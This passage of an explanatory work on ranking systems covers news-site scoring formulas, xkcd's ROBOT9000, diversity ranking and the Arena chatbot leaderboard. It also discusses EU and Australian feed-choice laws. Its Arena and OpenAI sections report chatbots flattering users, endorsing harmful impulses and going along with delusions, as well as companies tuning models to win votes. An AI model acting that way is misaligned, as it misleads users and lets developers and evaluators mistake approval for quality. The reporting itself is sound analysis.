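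Swedish Radio built a more detailed version, described in *This Swedish Radio algorithm gets reporters out in society* (Zachrison, 2020). Editors rate a story's magnitude from "light" to "extraordinary", choose its life span, and record whether it meets public service aims such as covering a neglected area or interviewing the people affected. The software turns these ratings into a score that starts falling as soon as the story appears. A major story might begin with 25 points and lead the page, but a newer, average story can overtake it within a couple of hours.

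Editors rated most items "standard", which left the software little basis for ordering them. But Zachrison also reports that the ratings encouraged reporters to leave the office more often, because being on location raised a story's score. Swedish Radio wanted this change, whereas Facebook's points led publishers to produce more divisive posts. The claim about reporters is the broadcaster's own assessment, and a reporter could presumably go on location just to raise a story's score.

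Schibsted's Norwegian newspaper *Aftenposten* is the only one of the three to have published its weights. Holzleitner, Leitner and colleagues (2025), in *Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services*, give the formula as

score = 0.50 × popularity + 0.25 × recency + 0.25 × performance

with each part on a scale from 0 to 100. Popularity is the number of recent clicks, and performance is the share of people who click when they see the story on the front page. The editors' news value enters only through "recency", which combines it with the time of publication.

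Suppose a report on an empty reservoir scores 30 for popularity, 95 for recency and 40 for performance, while one on a celebrity divorce scores 80, 50 and 70. The reservoir report gets 15 + 23.75 + 10 = 48.75 points, and the divorce report gets 40 + 12.5 + 17.5 = 70. Even a perfect recency score would raise the reservoir report's total only to 50. Readers' clicks determine three-quarters of the total, so the formula is much closer to engagement-based ranking than the talk of editorial values suggests.

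Editors at *Aftenposten* protect important stories mainly by choosing which stories the software may use, placing the first four by hand and fixing the positions of three or four more further down. Schibsted (2023) claims that a story with a high news value will rank high even if the reader has no interest in the topic. With the published weights, that is roughly true when one reader lacks interest, but not when hardly anybody clicks on the story.

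From November 2023 to January 2024, *Aftenposten* tested a personalised version on about 58,000 subscribers. It added a prediction of each reader's interest with a weight of 0.20 and reduced the other three weights to 0.40, 0.20 and 0.20. The share of displayed stories that readers clicked rose from 52.4 to 60.1 per cent. Most of the increase came from readers seeing 11.7 per cent fewer stories, since clicks per reader rose by only 1.2 per cent. Holzleitner and colleagues reasonably take this to mean that readers found what they wanted with less scrolling. Readers also saw a slightly more even mix of sections.

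The test counted only the stories that the software had placed, and it measured journalistic values by variety and popularity. It therefore can't show whether subscribers learned more or less of the day's important news. A short quiz for a random sample of readers in each group would have tested this more directly.

Click figures can't settle the question either, because newsrooms with quite different aims report similar gains. Winsnes reports in *Front Page Reinvented* that an earlier version of *Aftenposten*'s system, which combined news value with traffic and sales data, raised clicks from the front page by up to 10 per cent. Amedia, a chain of Norwegian local papers, lets software order entire front pages to maximise reading, and its *Trusting the machine* reports a gain of 18 per cent. Amedia also found that people clicked 29 per cent more often on stories its newsrooms considered critical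 when the software promoted them. *Beyond Optimizing for Clicks* (Lu, Dumitrache and Graus, 2020) describes a smaller test at a Dutch newspaper, which steered readers towards more dynamic articles without making the recommendations less accurate. Editors may be able to include some of their own values without losing many clicks, at least while these values don't conflict much with what readers like.

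### The chat channel that banned repetition

Novelty looks easier to measure than importance, because software can check whether something has appeared before. In January 2008 Randall Munroe, who draws the web comic xkcd, tried this on the comic's main chat channel, which had about 250 people in it and was filling with greetings, catchphrases and "lol". In a post on his blog, xkcd (2008), he proposed allowing only sentences that nobody had said there before.

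A friend known as zigdon wrote the program, which they called ROBOT9000. It compared each new line with two years of logs, about two million lines, ignoring punctuation, capital letters and nicknames. It muted anyone who repeated an earlier line, for two seconds the first time and four times longer with each further offence, so the sixth mute lasted about 34 minutes and the seventh more than two hours. The penalty halved every six hours.

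After a couple of weeks with about 60 active people, Munroe reported "good, solid chat between relative strangers, with very little noise". People who wanted to agree with someone had to say why, because "yeah" had already been used. Munroe expected that people would not run out of new sentences for at least a decade. These are the inventor's impressions of a small group that had chosen to try the idea, and nobody compared the channel with a similar one that had no filter.

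The program could test only whether a string of characters was new. Munroe admitted that adding random letters to "lol" made it acceptable, though a human moderator banned people who kept doing this. Users of the discussion site MetaFilter immediately saw that people could also get round the rule by rewording ordinary messages. In *Signal vs Noise, Bot Enforced* (2008), one user predicted that a birthday announcement would become "hello gentlemens! it dost be mine birthdays!", which another user thought would be an improvement.

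A scoreboard of the people who had gone longest without breaking the rule caused more trouble. It turned the channel into a contest in originality, which drove out ordinary conversation and gave people less reason to say anything interesting, so Munroe took it down. The filter worked best when people saw it as a mild nuisance to avoid while they talked about something else.

### Relevant, but different from the last result

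ROBOT9000 ignored relevance altogether. Search engines need results that fit the query without repeating one another, and in 1998 the computer scientists Jaime Carbonell and Jade Goldstein proposed a simple way to balance the two, called maximal marginal relevance. The software puts the most relevant item first. It then scores every remaining item as

λ × relevance − (1 − λ) × greatest similarity to any item already chosen

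picks the highest, and repeats the calculation for the next place. The designer sets λ between 0 and 1. At 1 the software ranks by relevance alone, and at 0 it looks only for items unlike those it has already picked.

Imagine that someone searches for news of a closed cycle lane. The software has put the council's notice, A, in first place. B is a newspaper's near-copy of the notice, C is a map of other routes and D is a recipe for soup. With λ at 0.5, the scores are:

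| Item | Relevance | Similarity to A | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, the near-copy | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.44 − 0.475 = −0.035 |
| C, the map | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.25 |
| D, the recipe | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.025 − 0 = 0.025 |

The map comes next, which is a good choice. But the recipe ranks above the near-copy, because an item can be different simply by having nothing to do with the subject. Gibberish got past ROBOT9000 for much the same reason. Raising λ reduces this problem but allows more repetition. With λ above about 0.75, the near-copy would take second place ahead of the map. Designers can also exclude everything below a minimum relevance before applying the formula. X's feed similarly trades some relevance for variety when it chooses posts that are less like one another.

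Similar wording is also a poor guide to whether a reader needs both items. If the council corrected its notice by changing one date, the correction would be almost identical to the original, so the formula would rank it lower.

### Finding the original report

Maximal marginal relevance removes near-copies from a list but doesn't identify which version came first. This matters to news publishers because a rival can rewrite a months-long investigation in twenty minutes. Google's results normally favoured the latest and fullest version of a story, which was often the rewrite.

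In September 2019 Richard Gingras, then Google's vice-president for news, announced that Google would show "significant original reporting" more prominently and keep it there for longer. Google also told its raters to give the highest marks to reporting that reveals something people would not otherwise have known, and to consider whether the publisher had a reputation for such work.

Gingras acknowledged that originality has no absolute definition. Publication time is an obvious but poor proxy, because the first outlet to copy a company's press release has done no reporting, while a paper that checks the figures publishes later. A later article can also contain the most important discovery in a story that somebody else broke. Links and credits help trace a story to its source, but only if the outlets that copied it include them. A system that relies on publishers' reputations may overlook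 a local blogger's scoop.

A more serious difficulty is that an invented story also counts as original. If a site makes up a scandal, no earlier article exists, and every outlet that repeats the claim will cite the site as the source. A search engine that favours original reporting therefore has to check accuracy separately, when there is little independent evidence to check against.

### Why new findings are more often wrong

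Even honest researchers will produce more false findings if they look for surprises. Suppose scientists test 1,000 surprising ideas, of which 100 are true. Their experiments detect 80 per cent of true effects and wrongly report an effect for 5 per cent of the false ideas. They will announce 80 true discoveries and 45 false ones, so only 64 per cent of the discoveries are true. If they test 1,000 less surprising ideas, of which 500 are true, they will announce 400 true discoveries and 25 false ones, so 94 per cent are true. A journal that prefers surprising results would therefore publish more errors even if its reviewers never missed a flaw.

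Repeating the experiments corrects much of this. Testing the 125 surprising discoveries again with the same error rates would confirm 64 true ones and about two false ones, so a confirmed discovery would have a 97 per cent chance of being true. A strict novelty score would rank these repeat experiments last. PLOS ONE accepts replications because it ignores novelty, and eLife recently created an article type for them. Behrens and two colleagues suggest in the eLife editorial that other journals may avoid replications to protect their impact factors.

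Importance is separate from novelty and accuracy. The photograph of an unrecorded beetle is new and accurate, but few people need to know about it. A notice that the reservoir is still four-fifths empty matters to everyone who drinks the water, even if it is in its tenth week and only the date has changed. ROBOT9000's rule against repetition would have muted the council for posting that warning again.

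## Chatbots ranked by users' votes

Chatbots write too many answers for anyone to rate them all one at a time, as reviewers and editors can do with papers and news stories, so developers rely heavily on users' opinions. The website Arena ranks chatbots by users' votes. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has also used its users' ratings to train a model. In both cases, people sometimes approved of answers for reasons that had little to do with whether the answers were right.

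Arena began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a project of the research organisation LMSYS. It became a company called LMArena in 2025 and took its present name in January 2026. By June 2026, Arena reported more than 10 million users a month and 82 million votes in total.

### From votes to scores

A visitor types a question and sees two answers without the names of the models that wrote them. The visitor votes for one answer, calls it a tie or says both are bad, and the site then reveals the names.

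Simply counting wins would favour a model that happened to face weak opponents. Arena therefore uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method for comparing competitors who have not all met. It gives each chatbot a score R, and the probability that a voter prefers A to B is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

The software calculates the scores that best fit the recorded votes. If model A scores 100 points more than model B, its chance of beating B is 1/(1 + 10^(−100/400)), or 64 per cent. If B also scores 100 points more than C, A should beat C 76 per cent of the time, even if no user has compared the two. This assumes that a single scale can describe every model, which is doubtful if A is better at programming and C at poetry.

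The gaps near the top are much smaller than 100 points. In the ranking for 16 to 22 November 2026, reported in IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), Google's Gemini 4 Carbon came first with 1527 points and Moonshot's Kimi K3 came 22nd with 1488. A 39-point lead means voters should prefer the first to the 22nd only about 56 per cent of the time.

Newer models don't always win more votes. A week earlier, according to IT之家, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were in the top eight, while the later Opus 4.8 was 27th. It may have been better at work that voters seldom ask for or can't check, or just less pleasant to talk to. Readers can't tell which from the score.

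### Length, formatting and good cheer

People often ask chatbots about things they don't know, so they may not be able to tell which answer is correct. Surge AI examined 500 of the site's votes and disagreed with 52 per cent of them. In one case, the winning answer included an invented line from *The Wizard of Oz*. Surge AI sells data to AI developers and has an interest in making free votes look bad, so its figure is best treated as a reason to check more votes.

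The site's own staff have measured some of what voters reward besides correctness. In August 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added four features of each answer to the model: its length and its numbers of headings, bold phrases and lists. On the scale used above, the formula becomes

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B + S)/400))

where S is the advantage, in points, that A gets from its style. To calculate S, the software multiplies the difference in each feature by a weight and adds up the results. It measures the difference in length as

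(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

so 20 extra words matter a lot when the other answer has 20 words (0.33) and hardly at all when it has 500 (0.02).

The software estimates the weights and the models' scores together. It can separate them because a model's answers vary in length from vote to vote, so the software can measure how much better the model does when it writes more than its opponent.

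Suppose chatbot A typically writes 600 words and chatbot B writes 200, so the difference is half their combined length, and the software gives length a weight of 80 points. A then gets 0.5 × 80 = 40 points from length. If voters choose A 59 per cent of the time, its lead is about 60 points before adjusting for length and about 20 after. With answers of equal length, A would win about 53 per cent of the time.

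Length mattered far more than the other three features. With the adjustment, two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. On hard questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place.

The adjustment can also remove credit that a model deserves. Explaining each step makes an answer to a mathematical question both longer and better, and the adjustment may treat some of that improvement as an effect of length. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and say they want to run randomised trials. One such trial could show voters long and short versions of an answer that contain the same facts.

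In a later analysis, Arena added emojis and tone. A language model classified each answer's tone from "very negative" to "very positive". Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64 per cent of the time, the win rate expected from a 100-point lead in rating. Neutral answers lost to those in every other tone except mildly negative. Very negative answers did surprisingly well, probably because some users ask chatbots to insult them for fun.

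A chatbot can flatter without sounding cheerful, though. It can tell someone in calm, plain prose that a foolish plan is sound, and neither adjustment would detect that flattery.

### Twenty-seven private versions

The most serious criticism of the ranking came in April 2025, in *The Leaderboard Illusion* by Singh, Nan and colleagues. They used data on two million votes and 243 models. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose models the site also ranked.

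Singh and colleagues found that some companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best one's score. Meta had 27 private versions on the site in the period before it released Llama 4, and Google had ten between January and March 2025. They found no private versions from academic laboratories.

Picking the highest of many scores raises the result even if all the versions are equally good, because each score contains some luck. If random error has a standard deviation of ten points, the higher of two identical models' scores will on average be about six points too high, and the highest of 27 about 20 points. To demonstrate this, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model without telling the site. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them.

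Arena replied that the scores' margins of error overlapped, so the difference was only statistical noise. That is true, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a company that can choose which score to publish can benefit from noise by publishing the higher one.

Arena had a better argument about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues simulated the gain and reported about 50 points from testing 20 versions but about 100 from testing ten, figures that are hard to reconcile. Arena pointed out that such results depend on how much the simulated versions differ, which the researchers had chosen. It calculated that the gain from 50 tests would be about 11 points after 3,000 votes and would disappear as new votes arrived. Even so, a temporary gain of 11 points would have lifted the model in seventh place to third in November 2026.

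New votes remove the luck, but if one of the 27 versions suits voters' tastes better, it will keep its higher score. Arena considers this a benefit, because the tests help companies find their best models. The benefit depends on whether the version voters like best is also the most accurate or useful.

The two sides also argued about data, which companies can use to train models to win votes:

- Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4 per cent of the site's data and Google 19.2 per cent. They put the share of fully open-source models at 8.9 per cent, and Arena objected that open models made up 40.9 per cent. The dispute is mostly about definitions. Singh and colleagues counted models with downloadable weights separately, at 29.7 per cent, and their two figures add up to 38.6.
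- In an experiment, Singh and colleagues raised the proportion of the site's data in a model's training from zero to 70 per cent. Its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses a language model as the judge, so the result doesn't show how human voters would react.

Arena denied favouring anyone. It said its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any company could submit as many versions as the system could handle. It promised to state this explicitly and to mark retired models. If a company had tested more than ten versions at once, the winner's score would be "provisional" until it received 2,000 new votes. These changes reduce the advantage from luck, but Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to go further by limiting companies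 to perhaps three private versions at a time and publishing every score.

Arena now has a commercial interest in good relations with the companies it ranks. It began selling evaluations to AI laboratories and other businesses in September 2025, and by June 2026 it put its annualised run rate at $100 million.

### The Llama that Meta didn't release

In April 2025 Meta announced that its new model, Llama 4 Maverick, had come second on LMArena. But the version on the site was an "experimental" one that Meta had customised for conversation, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). This version wrote long, heavily formatted answers with many emojis. The version people could download came 32nd when LMArena tested it.

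The site's style adjustment moved the customised version only from second to fifth. It seems to have corrected for only a small part of the gain from Meta's tuning, though small differences in score can move a model many places. The released model ranked 15th of 101 at the time on an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks (Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick*).

Meta had put "Experimental" in the model's name, and Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the rules didn't expressly forbid customised versions. LMArena said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the model to suit human preferences. The site published more than 2,000 of the model's contests so that people could judge for themselves. Meta denied a separate accusation that it had trained the model on test questions. Yann LeCun,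 then leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, later said that Llama 4's benchmark results "were fudged a little bit", with different models used for different tests, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.

Under Arena's policy in force since 30 April 2026, a company that wants a score before releasing a model must confirm in writing that the public will get the identical model. If the released model differs, Arena removes the model from the ranking until it has been tested again (Arena, 2026). This policy would have prevented Meta's substitution, but a company can still release the version tuned to please voters, which could be worse for users. LMArena said in June 2025 that helping models "optimize for millions of people's preferences" was "a positive thing" (LMArena).

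### Thumbs-up as a reward

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. Training on users' approval had led the new version to flatter people, encourage their anger and urge them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update went wrong. (Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to flatter and agree.) In one stage of training, the model writes answers, software scores them using several reward signals, and the training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The company has to choose the weight of each signal, as it would for a feed, but training changes what the model writes, whereas a feed's formula only selects from existing posts.

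The April update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI says the signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI had also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had seemed beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

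OpenAI didn't publish the weights, but an invented example shows how this could happen. Someone asks whether to send an angry letter of resignation tonight:

| Answer | Main signal | Thumbs signal | Score from main signal alone | Score with thumbs at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep on it first | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Send it, you deserve better | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.72 |

The flattering answer scores higher overall when the thumbs signal makes up more than a third of the total, even though the cautious answer does better on the main signal.

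OpenAI's checks didn't stop the release. Its offline tests, which use prepared questions, looked good, but none measured sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model. The trial relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so it largely measured the same approval that the training had rewarded, and a model that had learned to flatter would be expected to pass.

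Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. The company chose to rely on the favourable figures instead and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the model's previous version, which took about a day. The company said in its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

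OpenAI then promised to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release, even when user trials look good. It said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to expert testers and consider an extra trial phase for volunteers. These changes are sensible, particularly the first, which lets a qualitative warning override a popular result. But OpenAI didn't promise to stop using thumbs ratings as a reward. Ryan Lowe, a former employee, said in a comment quoted in *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem* that including thumbs-up data at all was "risky". A more cautious company could use the ratings only to find bad answers for people to examine. That would lose some information, but it wouldn't directly reward the model for making users feel good.

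### Approval and accuracy in 2026

Later research suggests that the GPT-4o update was an extreme case of a common problem. Lee (2026), in *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가*, describes a study by Myra Cheng, Dan Jurafsky and colleagues, published in *Science* in March 2026. The researchers gave 11 models real requests for personal advice. People had endorsed the behaviour described in 39 per cent of cases, and the models endorsed it far more often. Lee puts the gap at 49 percentage points, but English-language reports say "49 per cent more often", which would be a gap of 19 points.

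The team also used about 2,000 stories from a Reddit community, choosing ones where most commenters had decided that the writer was in the wrong. The models sided with the writer in 51 per cent of them. The commenters had heard only one side of each quarrel and may have misjudged some, but they are unlikely to have wrongly blamed the writer in half of them.

In experiments with 2,405 people, those who talked to a flattering AI became more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologise. They also trusted it more and were keener to use it again. A company that compared it with a less flattering version by trust or repeat visits would therefore have chosen the flattering one.

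Braeden Hall and William Hart found a similar conflict in an experiment published in October 2026. Lee (2026) reports in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* that 438 people discussed a relationship problem with a chatbot that agreed with them, one that challenged them or a popular chatbot with its usual settings. People liked the agreeable chatbot more, but felt they learned more from the challenging one and wrote longer, more developed replies to it. The popular chatbot had much the same effects as the agreeable one. People's feeling that they learned something is weak evidence that they did, since readers in the feed experiment found the most misleading posts the most insightful. The longer replies are better evidence that the challenge made people think.

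People can also prefer one source's work without thinking it is more accurate. In *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (2026), participants judged notes on offensive language by a human and an AI to be about equally accurate. But 43.9 per cent preferred the AI's notes overall and 23.4 per cent preferred the human's, apparently because of the AI's style and structure.

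Users' approval of the same model can also change over time. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied 1.26 million Arena votes, cast from May 2023 to August 2024, on models that had not changed. For 14 pairs of models that voters saw often in both years, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5 per cent in 2023 to 23.3 per cent in 2024. Individual voters became harsher too, so the change didn't come only from new people joining. But the stronger model in each pair still won about the same share of the votes that picked a winner.

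Comparing two answers therefore seems to give steadier results than judging whether one is good enough. A thumbs-up is a judgement that an answer is good enough, so ratings from different years may not mean the same thing. Chen and colleagues suggest keeping some unchanged models on a site as a reference. When they used other models' results to correct for the drift, the average rise in "both are bad" votes fell from 1.40 to 0.19 percentage points a month. The correction makes approval ratings easier to compare over time but doesn't make them more accurate.

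Developers can make their models less flattering. Anthropic reported in 2026, in figures quoted by Willison, that Claude was sycophantic in 9 per cent of conversations where people sought personal guidance, but in 25 per cent of those about relationships and 38 per cent of those about spirituality. A classifier, not independent judges, produced these figures. In a Georgia Tech simulation described by Lee, a single instruction not to simply agree reduced answers that went along with delusions by 73.8 per cent.

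Arena has reported on BullshitBench, a test that doesn't depend on votes. It gives models questions based on nonsense and checks whether they object. Among more than 80 models, the rate of clear objections ranged from 2 to 91 per cent. Arena could similarly check its main ranking by having specialists review a random sample of votes on questions with known answers, then publishing how often the wrong answer won.

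## Laws that let users switch off personalised ranking

In nearly every case so far, the organisation that ran a ranking system also chose its objective. The European Union and Australia have passed laws that let users refuse ranking that uses data about them to predict what will interest them. Both laws require platforms to offer an alternative but don't define a good feed, so their effects depend on what the alternative is and how many people choose it.

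### Feeds without profiling in Europe

The EU's Digital Services Act began to apply to the largest platforms in August 2023. Article 27 requires all but the smallest companies to state the main parameters of their recommendation systems in their terms and conditions, and to explain why some matter more than others. A company can comply without publishing numerical weights like X's.

Article 38 of the EU's Digital Services Act applies to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. For each recommendation system, they must offer at least one version that doesn't use profiling, which is the automated analysis of personal data to predict things like a person's interests. Fines under the Act can reach 6 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

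The Act lets platforms choose how to order a feed that doesn't use profiling. The Rundown AI's *Australia wants users to choose whether their default feed is personalized* reports that TikTok's version shows popular local and global videos. Europeans who turn off personalisation on TikTok's main feed therefore get a popularity ranking, with the herding that the Music Lab experiment demonstrated.

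The option also has to be easy to find and to stay on. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, sued Meta over both points. On 2 October 2025, four weeks before a national election, the Amsterdam District Court found that Facebook and Instagram hid the option and returned people to the profiled feed when they reopened the app or moved to another part of it. The court ordered Meta to give Dutch users a simple choice that lasts, or pay €100,000 for each day of delay, up to €5 million. Meta said it would appeal, and argued that the European Commission and regulators should enforce the Act, rather than national courts.

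The Commission has since turned to the ranking systems themselves. In January 2026 it extended an investigation of X to cover the company's move to recommendations based on Grok. In February it reached the preliminary view that TikTok's addictive design, including its highly personalised recommendations, broke the Act. The TikTok case could matter more than Article 38 because it might alter feeds even for people who never change their settings.

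### What Australia's Parliament passed

Australia's parliament passed the Digital Duty of Care Act on 25 November 2026, by 36 votes to 23 in the Senate and 97 to 43 in the House of Representatives, according to ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law, putting Big Tech at risk* (2026). The Act requires online services, including games and chatbots, to reduce foreseeable risks of serious harm.

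The Prime Minister of Australia's *My Feed, My Way* (2026) describes feed rules of the same name, which require social media platforms to notify new and existing users and ask which default feed they want. People over 16 can choose personalised recommendations or see only the friends and creators they follow. Australia has barred younger children from holding social media accounts since December 2025.

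Most of the changes between the September draft and November concerned the wider duty of care:

| | September draft | Law as passed |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum penalty | A$109.2 million | A$109.2 million or 5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater |
| Who can add new kinds of harmful content | The minister | Parliament |
| Lawsuits by people who suffer harm | Not included | Allowed |
| Exemptions | Low-risk or little-used services, if the minister agreed | Small businesses and religious organisations also carved out |
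| Details of the feed choice | Left to the minister | Left to the minister |
| Start of the duty | 12 months after royal assent | After a 12-month transition |

The government gave up the minister's power over content in October, as The Queenslander's *Algorithm changes set to pass after Labor backdown* (2026) reports. It agreed to the larger fines and the right to sue in exchange for the Greens' votes in the Senate. As part of the same deal, it promised to fine platforms that fail to protect users from addictive algorithms, according to The Queenslander's *Social media overhaul poised to pass as deal reached* (2026), which estimates that Meta could be fined around A$10 billion. The percentage exceeds the fixed sum for any company with a turnover above A$2.184 billion, and a court decides the actual amount.

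GeekRadar's *Australia’s online safety vote puts the default social feed in users’ hands* (2026) explains that the law gives the communications minister the power to decide which services must offer the choice and how the controls must work. Australians did not get the controls on the day of the vote. The government is consulting on the rules, and the wider duty should take effect around the end of 2027.

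The rules will need a precise definition of what users can switch off. Under the September draft of the Australian Government's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), a service has a "recommender feature" if it can select material using any information associated with a user's account. That information includes the list of accounts a user follows, so the definition, read literally, covers even a simple chronological feed.

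GeekRadar also points out that the government's description settles which accounts supply the posts, but not their order. A platform might therefore show only followed accounts and still rank their posts by predicted engagement. The European and Australian alternatives remove different things:

| Feed | Meets the EU requirement? | Fits the Australian description? |
|---|---|---|
| Followed accounts, newest first | Yes | Yes |
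| Followed accounts, ranked by predicted engagement | No | Perhaps |
| Popular posts from anyone | Yes | No |
| Personalised recommendations | No | No |

The September draft contained another rule that could affect ranking more than the feed choice does. Companies would have to assess risks in writing every year and before any change that could add new ones. Under this rule, Facebook would presumably have needed an assessment before it gave comments 30 points in 2018. But the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) argues that the draft's idea of safety was too narrow to cover risks to elections or media freedom, which are central to the EU's Act. An assessment of Facebook's change could therefore cover bullying and eating disorders but leave out the effect on political parties.

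### Who should have to act

The Australian government presents the feed choice as a transfer of power from companies to users. In *Australia unveils landmark Bill to let social media users opt out*, Pearlman (2026) quotes the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, as saying, "If people want to doomscroll… that's up to them." In the government's *Doorstop Canberra*, the communications minister, Anika Wells, makes the same case for people who want to keep the algorithm.

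*Instagram Chief warns against eliminating algorithms* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, replied that the app would be much less interesting without ranking and that creators would lose a way to reach an audience. Mosseri has a commercial interest, but his claim that the app would be less interesting fits what platforms see when they keep some users on chronological feeds. That claim is a better argument against abolishing ranking than against letting users switch it off, since anyone who finds the unranked feed dull can switch back.

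The American ambassador and Australia's opposition made a different objection, that large fines for vaguely defined harms will push platforms to censor lawful speech. The opposition leader, Angus Taylor, has promised to repeal the law if his party wins in 2028. Censorship is a serious worry about the wider duty of care, but the objection has little force against the feed choice, which removes no posts and lets everyone keep their recommendations if they want them.

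Many supporters of regulation wanted personalised ranking to be off unless users asked for it. Most of the experts in Pearlman's report would have preferred this, though they expected platforms to resist it more strongly. According to Macquarie University's *Australia could switch off social media algorithms under new law*, the Greens and the campaigner Chanel Contos also wanted platforms to get explicit consent first. People Before Profit's *Explanatory Memorandum Online Safety (Recommender Algorithms) Bill 2025* (2026) describes an Irish bill that would ban recommendation algorithms on video platforms for under-18s, and ban those based on profiling for adults who haven't opted in.

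Rintoul's *Social media laws* reports that Wells ruled out making the algorithm opt-in by default. The government also avoided calling its scheme opt-out, according to Information Age's *Digital duty of care to let Aussies opt out*, because a pop-up will ask people to opt in or out.

The default setting could make a large difference. At the rates Instagram saw when it tried hiding like counts, 72,000 people in a country with ten million users would turn recommendations off if they were on by default, while 3.5 million would leave them off if they were off by default. The second figure might be much lower in practice, because recommendations matter more to most people than like counts do. Rashina Hoda, a software engineer at Monash University, told Pearlman that years of default settings had left users with an "inertia" that could keep many from opting out.

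A compulsory question about which feed to use is a reasonable compromise, because it overcomes users' inertia without deciding for them. It works only if the rules cover the details that Meta got wrong in the Netherlands. They should set out what happens when someone closes the pop-up without answering, forbid a bright button for one choice and small grey text for the other, and require platforms to save the answer. GeekRadar suggests checking whether a following feed chosen on Friday is still selected when the user opens the app on Saturday.

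### Newest first rewards posting often

People often describe a chronological feed as having no algorithm. It does have one, and it gives every post a score:

score = −(age of the post)

The objective is recency, and the easiest way for an author to do well is to post again. If everyone posts at a steady rate, an author's share of a follower's feed is simply

author's posts per day / all posts per day from followed accounts.

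Suppose you follow 20 friends who each post once a day and one shop that posts 40 times a day, and you read the newest 30 posts each evening. That is half of the day's 60 posts, so you see about 20 from the shop and ten from friends, and you miss the other ten friends. If the shop doubles its output to 80, your 30 posts cover only the last seven hours or so, and you see about 24 from the shop and six from friends, though nobody's posts have become more interesting.

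Other shops then also have a reason to post more, to keep their share. Timing also matters, since a post published at three in the morning will be well down the feed by breakfast. In a Guardian report that Hutchinson cites, Mosseri warned that brand content would overwhelm users of an unranked Instagram. This is plausible because companies, unlike most people's friends, can pay someone to post all day.

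A platform could keep one account from crowding out others without personalised ranking. X lowers the score of each further post by the same author, and a platform could do something similar without profiling by showing the latest post from each followed account before a second from anyone. In the example, all 20 friends would appear in your 30 posts, however often the shop posted. You could also mute the shop, but that takes effort, and you might want to see one of its posts.

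Such a feed would satisfy the EU's Act and fit the Australian government's description. Australia's rules could usefully allow it, because a rule requiring strict chronological order would require feeds that favour frequent posters.

### Three months without ranking on Facebook and Instagram

The best test of a chronological feed on Meta's platforms is *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), by Guess, Malhotra and colleagues. With Meta's cooperation, they randomly gave some consenting American adults a newest-first feed for three months around the 2020 presidential election, while the others kept the usual ranking. The experiment covered about 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram. These are the approximate effects of the chronological feed:

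| | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent | −20% | −10% |
| Share of political posts | +15% | +5% |
| Share of posts from untrustworthy sources | +69% | +22% |

People with the chronological feed also liked and commented less, and spent some of the time they saved on other apps. On Facebook, they saw fewer uncivil posts and more posts from moderate friends and sources with politically mixed audiences. But Guess and colleagues detected no significant change in affective polarisation, views on political issues or political knowledge.

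The rise in posts from untrustworthy sources started from a low level, but it counts against the view that an off switch protects people from falsehoods. Brooke Nickel, a public health researcher at the University of Sydney, welcomed the Australian plan in Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION* (2026) partly because control over feeds could protect people from repeated exposure to misleading health claims. It could protect someone who follows reliable accounts and gets bad advice mainly from accounts they don't follow. But Facebook's ranking also penalised unreliable publishers, and a purely chronological feed does not.

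The size of the increase may be unusual, though. Bagchi and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, pointed out that Meta had introduced emergency measures around the election to limit unreliable news. For part of the experiment, the ranked feed therefore contained less unreliable news than it would have under Facebook's everyday ranking, which would make the chronological feed look worse by comparison.

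It is easier to read too much into the lack of change in attitudes. The experiment had enough participants to detect a large effect, but everyone else in the country kept the ranked feed, so publishers and politicians had no reason to write differently. The participants had also used the ranked feed for years before the experiment, and nobody tested its effect on people new to it.

### Switching ranking on and off on X

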